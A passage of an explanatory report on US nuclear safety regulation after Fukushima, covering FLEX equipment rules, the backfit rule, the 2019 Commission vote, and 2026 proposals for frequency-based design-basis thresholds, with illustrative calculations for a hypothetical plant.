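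The NRC's June 2013 vent order, EA-13-109, requires a strong, dedicated pipe that operators can use after core damage. The main route takes gas from above a large pool of water inside the containment, because the water traps much of the radioactive material first. The owner must then either add a route from the upper part of the containment or show how the crew would avoid needing one. The NRC did not require filters on these vents.

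Some other containments rely on electric igniters to burn off hydrogen before it can accumulate and explode. A blackout disables the igniters just when a damaged core might be producing hydrogen. Owners can restore power to them with portable batteries, small generators, or a larger FLEX generator.

### What section 50.155 requires

In 2019 the NRC put the orders on coping plans and pool instruments into a permanent rule, section 50.155 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC's text as it stood in July 2026 has eight paragraphs:

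- *(a) Who must comply.* The rule applies to every operating power reactor. After the owner has permanently shut a reactor down and removed its fuel, only the parts about the fuel pool apply, and they lapse once the pool is empty. Most of them lapse earlier if boiling alone would keep the fuel cool until help could arrive.
- *(b) Plans.* Owners need plans for natural events, assuming the loss of all alternating current and of normal access to the heat sink. They must be able to carry out these plans across the whole site and to bring in outside help for as long as the site needs it. They also need plans for losing a large area of the plant to explosions or fire, which is the 2002 requirement.
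- *(c) Equipment.* Equipment for natural events must be powerful enough for the job. Owners must give it "reasonable protection" against natural hazards as large as those in the plant's design basis.
- *(d) Training.* Owners must train the people who would carry out the plans.
- *(e) Fuel pools.* Owners must be able to read the water level from a distance until five years after a reactor last used any of the fuel in the pool.
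- *(f) Changes.* An owner may change its arrangements without asking the NRC, but must first show that they still meet the rule and must keep a record.
- *(g) Deadlines.* Most plants had until September 2021, and those subject to the order on vents had until September 2022.
- *(h) Old orders.* The rule replaces the two orders of March 2012 and some matching licence conditions.

"Reasonable protection" is a looser standard than the one for safety-related equipment, and the NRC applies it according to the equipment's function. A safety-related pump must meet the stricter standard for its role in responding to a pipe break, but only the looser one for its role in a FLEX plan.

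The draft rule would also have required minimum staffing and communications, regular drills, a defined chain of command, and a way to estimate the combined radioactive release from several reactors and pools. The NRC removed all of these. For most of them, it reasoned that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection and that turning guidance into law would not improve safety enough to justify a new requirement. It also argued that a fixed staffing rule might discourage an owner from devising a plan that needed fewer people.

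Owners still follow guidance on most of these points, but the rule now specifies crew training and pump capacity. Guidance covers the number of people available to connect the pumps, and an owner can change that number under paragraph (f) by showing that the plans would still work.

The rules the NRC proposed in July 2026 would instead define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events by the expected frequency of the initiating event, according to the NRC's public meeting slides, *Executive Order 14300* (2026). The least frequent events would need no regulatory treatment unless a regulation already requires owners to evaluate them. Section 50.155 is such a regulation and sets no minimum frequency for the loss of power it assumes, so the exception should cover that event.

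### What it cost

The NRC estimated that the average site spent about $29 million to meet the two orders of March 2012 and carry out related voluntary measures, in 2013 dollars. It would then spend about $170,000 a year to keep them up. The initial cost for the whole industry was about $1.9 billion. Order EA-12-049, the one that created FLEX, accounted for $24 million per site:

| Part of the FLEX programme | Average initial cost per site |
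|---|---|
| Initial response with installed equipment | $4.2 million |
| Portable equipment on the site | $6.9 million |
| Portable equipment held elsewhere | $2.0 million |
| Supporting functions | $2.3 million |
| Measures for external events | $6.8 million |
| Managing the programme | $2.0 million |

Portable on-site equipment accounts for less than a third of the total cost. Owners spent almost as much dealing with external events. Pool instruments added $3.8 million per site.

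These are averages, and some sites faced much larger costs. For example, a plant whose only water sources were one tank and a river might need a new tank strong enough to survive an earthquake and flying debris. The NRC's figure of $110,000 per site for the 2019 rule is much lower because it covers only the cost of checking existing arrangements against the new text.

### Evidence that it would work

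No American plant has yet had to rely on FLEX to save a core, so most of the evidence comes from tests of its parts. The owners of every operating plant have checked that staff can complete the urgent steps in time. Control room crews did timed drills in simulators, and other staff walked through the work outdoors. The owners compared the results with deadlines calculated for each plant, much like those in the timeline above.

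A walkthrough can show that the hoses reach and the fittings match, and a wrong fitting could defeat the whole plan. It shows less about how long the job would take in the dark, in floodwater, with colleagues injured. The industry's guidance calls for a full drill only once every eight years. If 60 sites each completed a drill without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 5 percent (3 divided by 60) under the statistical rule used earlier for reactor accidents, and that figure would apply only to drill conditions.

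Owners may also include the equipment in their risk assessments. Analysts must then estimate how often a portable pump or generator fails and how often the crew fails to connect it in time. Early data suggested that portable machines fail more often than comparable installed ones. The crew's failure rate is harder to estimate because analysts have no real events of this kind to calculate it from.

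If crediting FLEX equipment lowers a plant's calculated risk, the owner may also use the lower figure to argue for leaving an installed generator out of service longer. This may be reasonable if the risk estimates are right. But FLEX was attractive partly because it protected the plant against errors in such estimates, and an owner who uses it to justify longer outages of installed equipment gives up some of that protection.

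### Europe, France and Japan

European countries also tested their plants against assumed damage. In the stress tests of 2011 and 2012, owners in 17 countries had to assume that a reactor lost its power supplies and its heat sink one after another, however unlikely this was, and calculate how long it would take for the fuel to be damaged. They also had to look for cliff edges. Each country's regulator decided which improvements to require after these reviews. The European Commission estimated in 2012 that the improvements would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor, well above the American figure, though the European improvements covered a wider range of work.

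France chose both fixed and mobile equipment. Its regulator required a "hardened core" at each plant, a small group of systems that should keep working in conditions that would disable the rest. It includes an extra diesel generator for every reactor, in its own reinforced building, and an additional source of water. The power company EDF also set up a rapid action force of about 300 people at four regional bases. The force can bring pumps, generators and trained staff to any site within 24 hours. It also relieves exhausted crews, whereas the American national centres mainly supply equipment.

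A fixed generator can start within minutes and needs few people. But its designers still have to choose how strong an earthquake it must survive. The French regulator required the hardened core to withstand shaking at least 50 percent stronger than the plant's design earthquake, and no weaker than the shaking expected once in 20,000 years. If the estimated shaking is too low, the extra generator may fail with the others.

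Japan's new regulator made severe accident measures compulsory in July 2013. They had been largely voluntary before the Fukushima accident. Owners must keep mobile generators and pumps in separate places, and must be able to manage an accident for seven days with what is already on site. Boiling water reactors need filtered vents. Plants must also build a separate emergency facility, with its own control room, in case an aircraft attack destroys the main one. In March 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant in southern Japan had to shut down because its emergency facility was not finished by the deadline.

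The IAEA's design extension conditions remain closer to a list, since the designer of a new plant selects combinations of failures, such as a blackout, and provides equipment for each. The European Pressurised Reactor, for example, has four main emergency generators and two smaller ones of a different type for use if all four fail. The 2016 edition of the IAEA's design requirements also calls for features that let crews connect portable equipment safely, which gives a plant some protection against combinations its designers did not select.

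### People, time and storage

Portable equipment works only if people can fetch it from an intact store and connect it in time. At Fukushima, Units 2 and 3 kept some cooling for well over a day after the flood, so an American crew following a plan like the one above would have had ample time at both if its equipment had survived. Unit 1 lost its cooling at about the time of the flood, and a pump that took eight hours to connect would probably have arrived too late. FLEX relies on installed equipment for the first few hours, so a plant that loses all of that equipment at once would not have those hours to connect the portable equipment.

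A failure at one reactor can also ruin the work at the next, as the explosions at Fukushima did. The order requires plants to plan for every reactor at once, which provides enough pumps and people but doesn't guarantee that they can work next to a reactor whose core is already melting.

Paragraph (c) requires owners to protect the stored equipment only against hazards as large as those in the plant's original design basis. A divided Commission chose that level in 2019 over newer hazard estimates. A flood above it could disable both the installed and the portable generators.

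Defenders of FLEX can reply that a pump on a trailer doesn't have to be stored near the installed pumps. An emergency generator has to be close to the equipment it supplies, but portable equipment can be kept in a shed on higher ground. At Fukushima Daiichi, a shed on the part of the original bluff that TEPCO had not dug away would have stayed dry in a tsunami of any height proposed for the site.

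The invented plant shows how much the store's location matters. If the store is on low ground and the flood reduces the crew's chance of success from nine in ten to one in two, the core damage frequency is about 51 in a million per year instead of 11. Moving the store uphill would lower that frequency by 40 in a million per year, while halving the failure rate in every other kind of blackout would lower it by less than one.

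## How much protection the law requires, and at what cost

By 2019, most American owners had new estimates showing that floods could exceed their plants' design levels and threaten both the FLEX equipment and the installed generators. The NRC did not make a general rule requiring owners to prepare for those floods, mostly for legal reasons. Once a plant has a licence, the NRC must justify any new requirement under a fixed legal test. A newly recognised hazard therefore leads to changes at a plant only if the NRC can meet that test or the owner acts voluntarily.

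### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a plant to provide "adequate protection to the health or safety of the public". Section 161 also lets the NRC set requirements to "minimize danger to life or property". The Act does not define adequate protection, and neither section mentions cost.

A backfit is a new requirement imposed on a plant that already has a licence or approval. The NRC imposed so many after Three Mile Island that owners complained of never-ending modifications, and in 1985 the Commission tightened its backfit rule, section 50.109 of Title 10. NRC staff now had to show that a backfit would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the new wording let the NRC consider cost even when a plant's protection was inadequate.

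In August 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without regard to cost, and may consider cost only when it asks for more than that. The judges struck down the 1985 rule, calling it "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness", but said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it in 1989, even though the NRC had still not defined adequate protection.

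Under the revised rule, the NRC can justify a backfit in one of three ways:

- *Compliance.* The plant does not meet its licence or the existing rules, and the change would correct this.
- *Adequate protection.* The plant needs the change for adequate protection, or the NRC has decided to raise the level that counts as adequate. Cost is irrelevant to this decision.
- *Cost-justified improvement.* The change would bring a substantial increase in overall protection, and its direct and indirect costs are justified by that increase.

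The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its rules is adequately protected. A comment in the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016) quotes the agency's 1988 explanation that only "significant new information", or a showing that the rules miss a significant safety issue, can overcome this presumption. The original list of accidents therefore helps define the level of safety that a critic must prove inadequate.

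For a cost-justified improvement, analysts multiply the reduction in accident frequency by the harm an accident would do and by the plant's remaining years. Suppose a $5 million measure would prevent nearly all core damage at the invented plant used earlier. The plant will run for another 25 years, and a melted core would do $5 billion of harm. The plant's risk assessment, which omits floods, gives a core damage frequency of 7 in a million per year. The measure is then worth about $0.9 million (0.000007 × 25 × $5 billion) and fails the test. With the flood included, the frequency is 107 in a million, the benefit is about $13 million, and the measure passes easily. (A real analysis would also discount future benefits.)

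### The orders of March 2012

The NRC justified the FLEX order as necessary for adequate protection, citing uncertainty about extreme external events and the possibility that a single event could defeat prevention, mitigation and emergency planning at once. It therefore did not have to show that the equipment was worth its average cost of $24 million per site. Showing this would have been difficult without a reliable estimate of how often such events occur.

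With the order, the Commission raised the level of protection it considered adequate, after seeing the damage a tsunami had done at Fukushima. Owners had several years to comply and could keep operating their plants in the meantime. The task force on Fukushima had concluded in July 2011 that continued operation posed no imminent risk.

The Commission exempted the order on fuel-pool instruments, issued the same day, from the backfit rule, presumably because it was harder to argue that a water-level gauge was essential to adequate protection. The exemption shows that a majority of commissioners can set the rule aside when they agree that a measure is worth having.

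### The task force's first recommendation

The first of the task force's 12 recommendations concerned the whole system of rules. The task force called the existing requirements for events beyond the design basis a "patchwork", much as another NRC task force had complained of a "quiltwork" in 1979. The 2011 task force wanted a coherent category of "extended design-basis" requirements that would cover blackouts, failed shutdowns and large fires, with common standards for choosing events and for equipment quality.

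The Commission told its staff to consider this recommendation separately from the urgent work. In December 2013 the staff proposed a more modest version, with a "design-basis extension" category for future rules and a policy statement on defence in depth. The Commission rejected both in May 2014 and closed the recommendation. It again declined to create the category in 2016, after a wider review of how the NRC uses risk.

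There was a reasonable case against writing a new framework. According to the NRC, the task force itself had found that the existing system "has served the NRC and the public well", and the FLEX order had already dealt with the most obvious gap. The work would have taken years of staff time and might not have made any particular plant safer.

But without the category, the NRC has to decide for each new rule how strong the equipment must be and which hazards it must survive. The 2019 dispute was over this. With common standards, the Commission would have had to settle the principle before it knew which plants would have to pay, though the disagreement about cost would have remained.

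### Filters on the vents

In November 2012, NRC staff recommended filtered vents for the 31 American boiling water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments. The filter traps most of the radioactive particles when operators release gas to keep the containment from failing. Several European countries already used filtered vents. The staff estimated the cost at about $15 million per reactor, compared with about $2 million for an unfiltered vent that could work after core damage.

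The staff's calculation did not show that the filters were worth the money. The staff valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $2,000. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The staff argued that the Commission should also consider factors the calculation could not capture, such as uncertainty in the accident frequencies and the containment's importance as the last barrier.

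The result depends heavily on the estimated harm from a rare, extreme accident. Suppose a reactor with 25 years left has a core damage frequency of 20 in a million per year. If a filter would prevent $5 billion of harm in each accident, it is worth $2.5 million, far less than it costs. If it would prevent $97 billion, the amount a Tokyo court once ordered four TEPCO executives to pay, it is worth about $48 million. The $48 million figure is too high because a filter would not prevent all the losses from such an accident.

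In March 2013 the Commission ordered vents that could work after core damage, which it considered a cost-justified improvement. It declined to order filters and asked the staff to study them and their alternatives further. One alternative was to pump water onto the molten fuel, which cools it and traps some of the radioactive material. The staff later found that filters would reduce the remaining risk by too little to justify them, and the Commission ended the work in August 2015.

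FLEX had already lowered the risk by then, so a filter could prevent less. At the invented plant, portable equipment cut the core damage frequency from 107 to 11 per million reactor-years. A measure that halves the frequency would lower it by about 53 if it came first and by about 5 if it came after FLEX. An owner who has just paid for one safeguard can fairly object to paying full price for a second that does much less, but the calculation favours whichever measure the regulator considers first and assumes that measure will work.

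### New estimates of floods and earthquakes

On the day it issued the 2012 orders, the NRC asked every owner to recalculate its site's flood and earthquake hazards using the methods for new reactors. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the owners' correspondence in 2019 and found that 54 of about 60 plants had at least one flood hazard above the level they were designed for. Intense rain on the site exceeded the design level at 53 plants, river flooding at 25 and storm surge at 19. At about 20 sites, the new earthquake estimates were far enough above the design level that the NRC asked for a full seismic risk assessment.

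A flood above the design level does not necessarily damage a plant. The NRC also pointed out that the new methods use deliberately cautious assumptions because they are meant for setting the design basis of new plants. Even so, the results mean that the NRC would require a new reactor at many of these sites to withstand worse floods than the reactor already operating there.

### What the 2016 draft would have required

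In December 2016, NRC staff sent the Commission a draft final rule on beyond-design-basis events. If new estimates of flood or earthquake hazards exceeded a plant's design basis, the rule would have required the owner to prepare for the higher flood or stronger earthquake. The owner could have used its existing FLEX plan, a modified version, or a separate plan for that event. For example, an owner expecting a slow river flood might have days to shut the reactor down and move equipment uphill.

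The staff argued that this was not a backfit, because they considered addressing the newer hazards an essential part of what the 2012 order already required. The order had required "reasonable protection" for FLEX equipment without specifying a level, because the new hazard estimates were not ready. The industry guidance for the order called for owners to use the most recent flood analysis for their site. Many owners used their best estimate of the hazard, added a margin, and wrote in their plans that they would address the new results when they had them.

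The NRC estimated that the draft would have cost about $1.7 million per site at first and $23,000 a year after that, mostly because of the re-evaluated hazards. The initial cost for the whole industry would have been about $128 million. Any owner that needed more protection than the estimate assumed could have paid much more.

### The vote of 24 January 2019

The commissioners approved a shorter rule by three votes to two, along party lines. Exchange Monitor reports that the Republicans Kristine Svinicki, David Wright and Annie Caputo voted for it, and the Democrats Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Wright and Caputo had joined the Commission after the staff submitted the draft. Most of the changes the majority made concerned matters that owners were already handling under NRC guidance:

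| Subject | Draft of 2016 | Final rule of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Floods and earthquakes above the design basis | Owners must address the new estimates | No general requirement; the NRC considers each plant separately |
| FLEX and ordinary emergency procedures | Owners must make them work together | Guidance only |
| Staffing and communications | Owners must have enough of both | Guidance only |
| Training | Owners must use a set method for designing and checking it | Owners must provide it; guidance covers the method |
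| Drills of the FLEX plans | First within four years, then every eight years | Guidance only |
| Initial cost per site | $1.7 million | About $110,000 |

A marked-up copy of the backfitting assessment contains both the staff's 2016 argument and its replacement, which are based on different interpretations of the same episode. In November 2014 the staff had asked the Commission to affirm that FLEX plans must be able to cope with the re-evaluated floods to ensure adequate protection. In March 2015 the Commission approved two of the staff's three recommendations, including that owners needed to address these floods in their plans. The staff took this to mean that the rule should follow the Commission's decision.

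The final version of the assessment emphasises that the Commission never affirmed that this was necessary for adequate protection. If it had, it would also have had to consider whether the plants posed an imminent threat. Without that finding, the rule could cover the new hazards only as a cost-justified improvement, and the NRC concluded that a general requirement would not improve safety substantially. It would instead consider backfits one plant at a time. The three commissioners in the majority also objected to imposing a binding duty on owners through an internal memorandum to the staff, the form in which the Commission had recorded its 2015 decision.

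Burns wrote that the final rule would "significantly weaken what will be the agency's most enduring action" after Fukushima. He accused the majority of effectively dismissing the 2015 decision. Baran objected that owners would have to prepare only for hazards that engineers had typically calculated decades earlier, when they knew much less about floods and earthquakes. He also opposed removing the requirements for drills, staffing and coordinated procedures.

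The majority had a good point about procedure. An instruction to staff is not a rule, and if the Commission wanted to redefine adequate protection, it should have said so openly and explained why. But the question about an imminent threat was not a strong reason to avoid that decision. In 2012 the NRC called FLEX necessary for adequate protection but let plants keep running for years before they had it. It could have done the same for better-protected equipment.

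On the practical question, the dissenters had the stronger argument. FLEX is for events beyond the design basis, but the rule requires owners to protect it only against hazards within the design basis. The owners had just spent several years producing better estimates, and the draft rule let them choose how to respond. Still, the vote removed no equipment and did not stop the NRC from acting at a particular plant, and owners who had already protected their equipment against higher floods had little reason to undo the work. Maria Korsnick, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, said the industry had added more than $4 billion of equipment for events beyond the design basis.

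### The case for a high bar

Owners decide whether to build or keep a plant partly based on what the regulator requires. If the NRC could change those requirements whenever its staff had a new idea, an owner could not predict the cost of running the plant for another 20 years. A formal test for changes also makes staff explain what each one would achieve. In the years after Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded many changes at once, and some of them competed for the same engineers.

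Plant owners have limited attention as well as limited money. When one commenter on an earlier version of the rule, published in November 2015, asked for drills every year or two, the NRC refused because more frequent drills would take resources away from preparing for more likely accidents. A crew practising for an extreme flood has less time to practise for small leaks, which are much more common.

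Each safeguard added to a plant also reduces risk by less than the one before. The NRC gave this sort of reason for not requiring software that could estimate the combined radioactive release from several reactors and spent fuel pools. Events that damage several reactors or pools at once made up a very small part of the total risk, so the software could not reduce that risk substantially.

### The case against it

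These arguments are strongest when regulators know the risk fairly well. At the invented plant they do not, because the assessment omits the flood. That omission leaves the plant vulnerable and also makes the $5 million measure look too expensive, so the measure fails. NRC staff can add qualitative arguments, as they did for the filters, but a commissioner can easily reject an argument without numbers.

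The test can also count against requiring a safeguard that owners have already adopted voluntarily. Every operating plant had installed the software for estimating combined releases, and the NRC expected owners to keep it, so under the test, requiring it would have added little. The severe accident guidelines also remain voluntary, after the Commission decided that the case for requiring them was insufficient. But inspectors had found in 2011 that many sites did not keep these guidelines up to date, so a regulator that treats voluntary measures as permanent will underestimate the value of requiring them.

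The NRC must justify even small additions to a plant's duties. The 2019 rule extended one duty at some newer plants until the owner certifies that the fuel has been removed from the reactor. The duty had previously ended when the owner certified that the reactor had permanently shut down. The extension might last only days or weeks, but the NRC classified it as a backfit and had to explain why adequate protection required it.

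Other countries put more of the burden on the owner. In France, the regulator reviews each reactor every ten years against current safety standards and can require improvements. Since Fukushima, Japanese law has let the regulator apply new standards to existing plants, and a reactor at Sendai had to shut down after missing its deadline in 2020. Such rules make it easier to correct an old design basis, but they can require expensive work and long shutdowns to prevent accidents that might never have happened.

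The American test could keep its cost limit and still treat new hazard estimates differently. The NRC could require an owner whose latest flood estimate exceeds the design level to show that its equipment would survive, or explain why protecting it would cost too much. The NRC would no longer have to prove a substantial gain first, and an owner with a sound answer would not have to build anything. The 2016 draft came close to this, although its justification was that the duty already existed.

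### The September 2026 proposal

On 11 September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules, separate from its July proposal on licensing. One change would update how the agency sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, and another would vary earthquake design requirements more according to risk (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The September proposal, titled "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", had gone to the White House for review on 17 July (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

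The proposal implements Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order directed the NRC to set stringent thresholds for demanding design changes once a reactor is under construction. A similar approach to operating plants would make backfits harder to impose. The NRC could, for example, raise the gain that counts as substantial or require more senior approval for a backfit. But it could not change its own rule to consider cost in decisions about adequate protection, because the court held in 1987 that the Act itself forbids this.

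The public had 30 days to comment after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register, so the comment period ended in October at the earliest. Judging by gHale's report on the first rule completed under the order, neither this proposal nor the July one was final by late October.

The NRC has also applied a cost test to an existing requirement. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that in December 2025 the agency proposed letting its aircraft impact rule lapse. The rule requires designers of new reactors to assess a crash by a large airliner, and the NRC said the safety gain did not justify the cost. Under the backfit rule, an owner facing a new requirement is entitled to an analysis of whether it is worth having, but people living near a plant have no matching right to an analysis of what they would lose when the NRC removes a requirement.

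## Risk-informed and performance-based rules in place of a fixed list

The backfit rule limits what the NRC can demand of a licensed plant, but the NRC has more freedom with unbuilt reactors. Since 2020 it has let the designers of some new reactors derive their accidents from a risk assessment instead of from Chapter 15. In July 2026 it proposed frequency thresholds for deciding which events belong in the design basis of a new plant.

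### What the terms mean

A *prescriptive* rule specifies the means, as the 1980 fire rule did by requiring owners to keep redundant cables 20 feet apart. A *performance-based* rule sets a measurable result and lets the owner choose how to meet it. For example, the 1974 cooling rule caps the temperature of the fuel cladding at 2,200°F, partly because hotter cladding becomes brittle. Under an optional alternative that the NRC proposed in 2026, the owner would have to deal with whatever degrades the cladding, including brittleness, and the 2,200°F figure would move into guidance as one acceptable limit. A manufacturer with a new alloy could then justify a different limit.

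The NRC's decisions are meant to be *risk-informed*, which means that a risk estimate counts alongside engineering rules and judgement. A *risk-based* decision follows from the estimate alone. For example, a regulator might approve every plant with an estimated core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year and reject all the others. The NRC has never licensed plants this way. White likewise argues that meeting risk metrics for new reactors would help to show adequate protection but would not be enough without other safety limits.

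Another part of the 2026 proposal limits the changes an owner can make to a plant without asking the NRC first. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, gives the limits. A change would have to add less than 0.5 in a million per year to the core damage frequency and less than 0.05 in a million per year to the large early release frequency. The plant's totals would have to stay below the usual working limits of 100 and 10 in a million per year, respectively. The owner would also have to show that the plant keeps adequate defence in depth and safety margins.

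Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to make a change that adds 0.4 in a million to the core damage frequency. The plant's risk assessment gives a current frequency of 7 in a million, so the change passes easily. With the omitted flood included, the current frequency is 107 in a million, so the plant was over the limit even before the change. The checks on defence in depth and margins are there partly to catch such errors, but they have to be done well.

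### The Licensing Modernization Project

Chapter 15 is written for water-cooled reactors. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium can't have a pipe break in which high-pressure water flashes to steam, because the sodium is at close to atmospheric pressure. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and Chapter 15 has no family of accidents for either hazard.

The Southern Company, an American utility, led the Licensing Modernization Project to solve this problem, with support from the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Energy Institute published the method in 2019 as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in June 2020 for reactors not cooled by water. It has five steps:

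1. The designer carries out a risk assessment of the plant and groups similar accident sequences together.
2. The designer sorts the groups by frequency. Those expected more than once in 100 years are anticipated occurrences. Those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per year are design-basis events, and those from there down to 5 in 10 million are beyond-design-basis events.
3. The designer plots each group on a graph of frequency against the radiation dose to a person at the site boundary, and compares it with a target line.
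4. The designer chooses which equipment will be safety-related, then analyses the design-basis events again on the assumption that only this equipment works. These stricter cases are the plant's design-basis accidents.
5. A panel of engineers reviews the defence in depth and looks for places where safety relies too heavily on one barrier or one assumption.

The target line descends from Farmer's curve. It allows a dose of 1 rem for a sequence expected once in 100 years, 25 rem at once in 10,000 years, and 750 rem at once in 2 million years. A sequence expected once in 1,000 years may give about 5 rem. If the designer calculates 2 rem for such a sequence, it passes, but at 12 rem the designer has to make the accident rarer or the release smaller.

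The method also requires the designer to total the risk from all sequences and compare it with the NRC's safety goals for prompt deaths and cancer. The frequencies are per plant, not per reactor, so an accident that damages several small reactors on one site counts as one event with a larger dose.

The invented plant loses the grid once in 20 years. If its generators fail independently, it loses the grid and both generators together in about 20 of every million years. No general rule covered that combination until 1988. Under NEI 18-04, the designer would have seen it on the graph as a beyond-design-basis event as soon as somebody drew the event tree. The flood would still have been missing, because nobody had put it in the tree.

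### Part 53

NEI 18-04 is a method for satisfying the old rules, which the NRC wrote with water-cooled reactors in mind. In 2019, in response to the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, the agency began work on rules that would suit any reactor. These became Part 53 of Title 10, which took effect on 29 April 2026. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, Part 53 covers traditional reactors as well as those with new fuels, coolants and sizes. Applicants may still choose the older Parts 50 and 52.

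An applicant under Part 53 builds its own list of events. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* gives guidance on identifying the initiating events, working out the sequences that could follow each one, and selecting the licensing events from those sequences. The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 still required applicants to analyse a set of design-basis accidents, assuming that only safety-related equipment works.

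The law firm Beveridge & Diamond tells its clients in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* that the new freedom brings more analytical work, because applicants have to develop robust risk models and show that the design meets performance-based criteria. A company with a conventional water-cooled design may find it cheaper to work through Chapter 15, where the NRC has already chosen the events to analyze.

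### Executive Order 14300 and the July 2026 proposal

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. It directed the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The AEC's reviewers had also used the word "credible" in the 1950s, but without defining it numerically.

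The NRC responded with a 553-page proposal on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) counts 17 measures in the proposal, from quality assurance to emergency planning. The NRC estimates that they would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion in total, or $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year.

The proposal would define both design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, which the NRC's main list of definitions has never done. The numbers are in a draft guide, DG-1454, which the Advisory Committee's letter describes:

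| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Category | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design-basis event | Cautious analysis, as in Chapter 15, to show that the safety-related equipment is adequate |
| Less than 1 in 10,000, down to 1 in a million | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic analysis, which may count on any equipment the event does not disable |
| Less than 1 in a million | Not credible | None, unless another rule names the event |

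An event's row depends on the upper 95 percent bound on its frequency, a value the analyst is 95 percent confident the true frequency does not exceed. For events in the middle row, the applicant must also examine the main uncertainties, look for cliff edges (where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse), and show adequate defence in depth and safety margins. Station blackouts and failed shutdowns go in the middle row however rare they are, because separate rules cover them. The guide also lets the applicant use qualitative arguments to screen out some events as not credible.

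The NRC put the numbers in guidance so that an applicant could justify a different approach without requesting an exemption. The agency could also change the numbers later without changing the rule. The definitions would be compulsory only for applications submitted at least 180 days after the final rule took effect, though existing owners could adopt them.

DG-1454 sorts initiating events, while NEI 18-04 sorts whole accident sequences. The NRC explains that sequence frequencies usually require a full risk assessment, and it did not want to add that burden to Part 50. But the difference affects which accidents the applicant considers. At the invented plant, the initiating event is the loss of the grid, which happens once in 20 years and is clearly design-basis. The analyst then assumes that one generator fails, as the single-failure criterion requires, and never classifies the sequence in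 which both fail. For existing types of plant, the blackout rule covers that sequence anyway. But a new type of reactor might depend on air dampers or a sodium pump instead of diesel generators, and no special rule would cover the failure of all of those.

In July 2026, NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the Commission would review a final version of the rule around the end of the year "or perhaps early next year". At a public meeting in August, the agency said it expected to publish the final rule in December. The public comment period closed on 31 August, and in late October the thresholds were still a proposal.

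### Two events near a threshold

Suppose analysts estimate the frequency of a valve failure at 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with an upper 95 percent bound of 1.2 in 10,000. The best estimate puts the failure in the middle row of the table, but the failure is a design-basis event because the bound is above 1 in 10,000. The applicant has to analyse it cautiously and rely only on safety-related equipment.

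Now suppose the company tests more valves. Its best estimate stays the same, but the extra data bring the upper bound down to 9 in 100,000. The failure becomes a beyond-design-basis event, even though its actual frequency has not changed. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, because an applicant who knows little about an event has to prepare for it more thoroughly and so has a reason to find out more. Like any uncertainty range, however, the bound does not account for a cause of failure that everyone has overlooked.

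Operating records alone can rarely show that an event's frequency is below these thresholds. By the 3-divided-by-*N* rule used earlier, showing a frequency below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without the event, and 1 in a million would take 3 million. All the world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Most of the "data-backed" frequencies will therefore have to come from component tests, physical models and expert judgement.

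The second example concerns how an applicant counts events. A cooling pipe has an upper bound of 1.8 in 10,000 for a break anywhere along its length, which makes the break a design-basis event. If an analyst divides the pipe into three sections and lists a break in each as a separate event, each with a bound of 6 in 100,000, all three are beyond design basis. The three bounds add up to the original figure only if the uncertainties rise and fall together, but the effect is similar if they don't. Similarly, at the lower threshold, an event at 2.4 in a million that is split into three at 0.8 in a million would need no analysis.

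The NRC says that DG-1454 describes acceptable ways to identify and group initiating events so that each falls in the right category. It is reasonable to treat the three breaks as one event if they drain the same part of the plant and require the same pumps. But if a break in one section floods the room that houses the backup pumps, the analyst should list it separately, because grouping it with the others would hide the worst case. Reviewers will have to judge whether a designer split an event for a sound technical reason or for convenience. Under NEI 18-04, the designer gains less by splitting an event, because the risk from every part still counts toward the plant's total.

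### Whether the largest pipe breaks leave the design basis

The definitions in DG-1454 would not by themselves remove the large pipe break from the design basis, however rare it is, because the 1974 cooling rule names it. A separate part of the July proposal, the optional section 50.46a, would remove it for owners who choose to use that section. Section 50.46a revives a draft that NRC staff sent to the Commission in 2010 and that never became a rule.

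The 2010 draft divided pipe breaks at a "transition break size". Smaller breaks would have remained design-basis accidents, while larger ones, up to the complete rupture of the biggest pipe, would have been treated less strictly because they were much less likely. The NRC now proposes to build on that draft and treat the larger breaks as beyond design basis.

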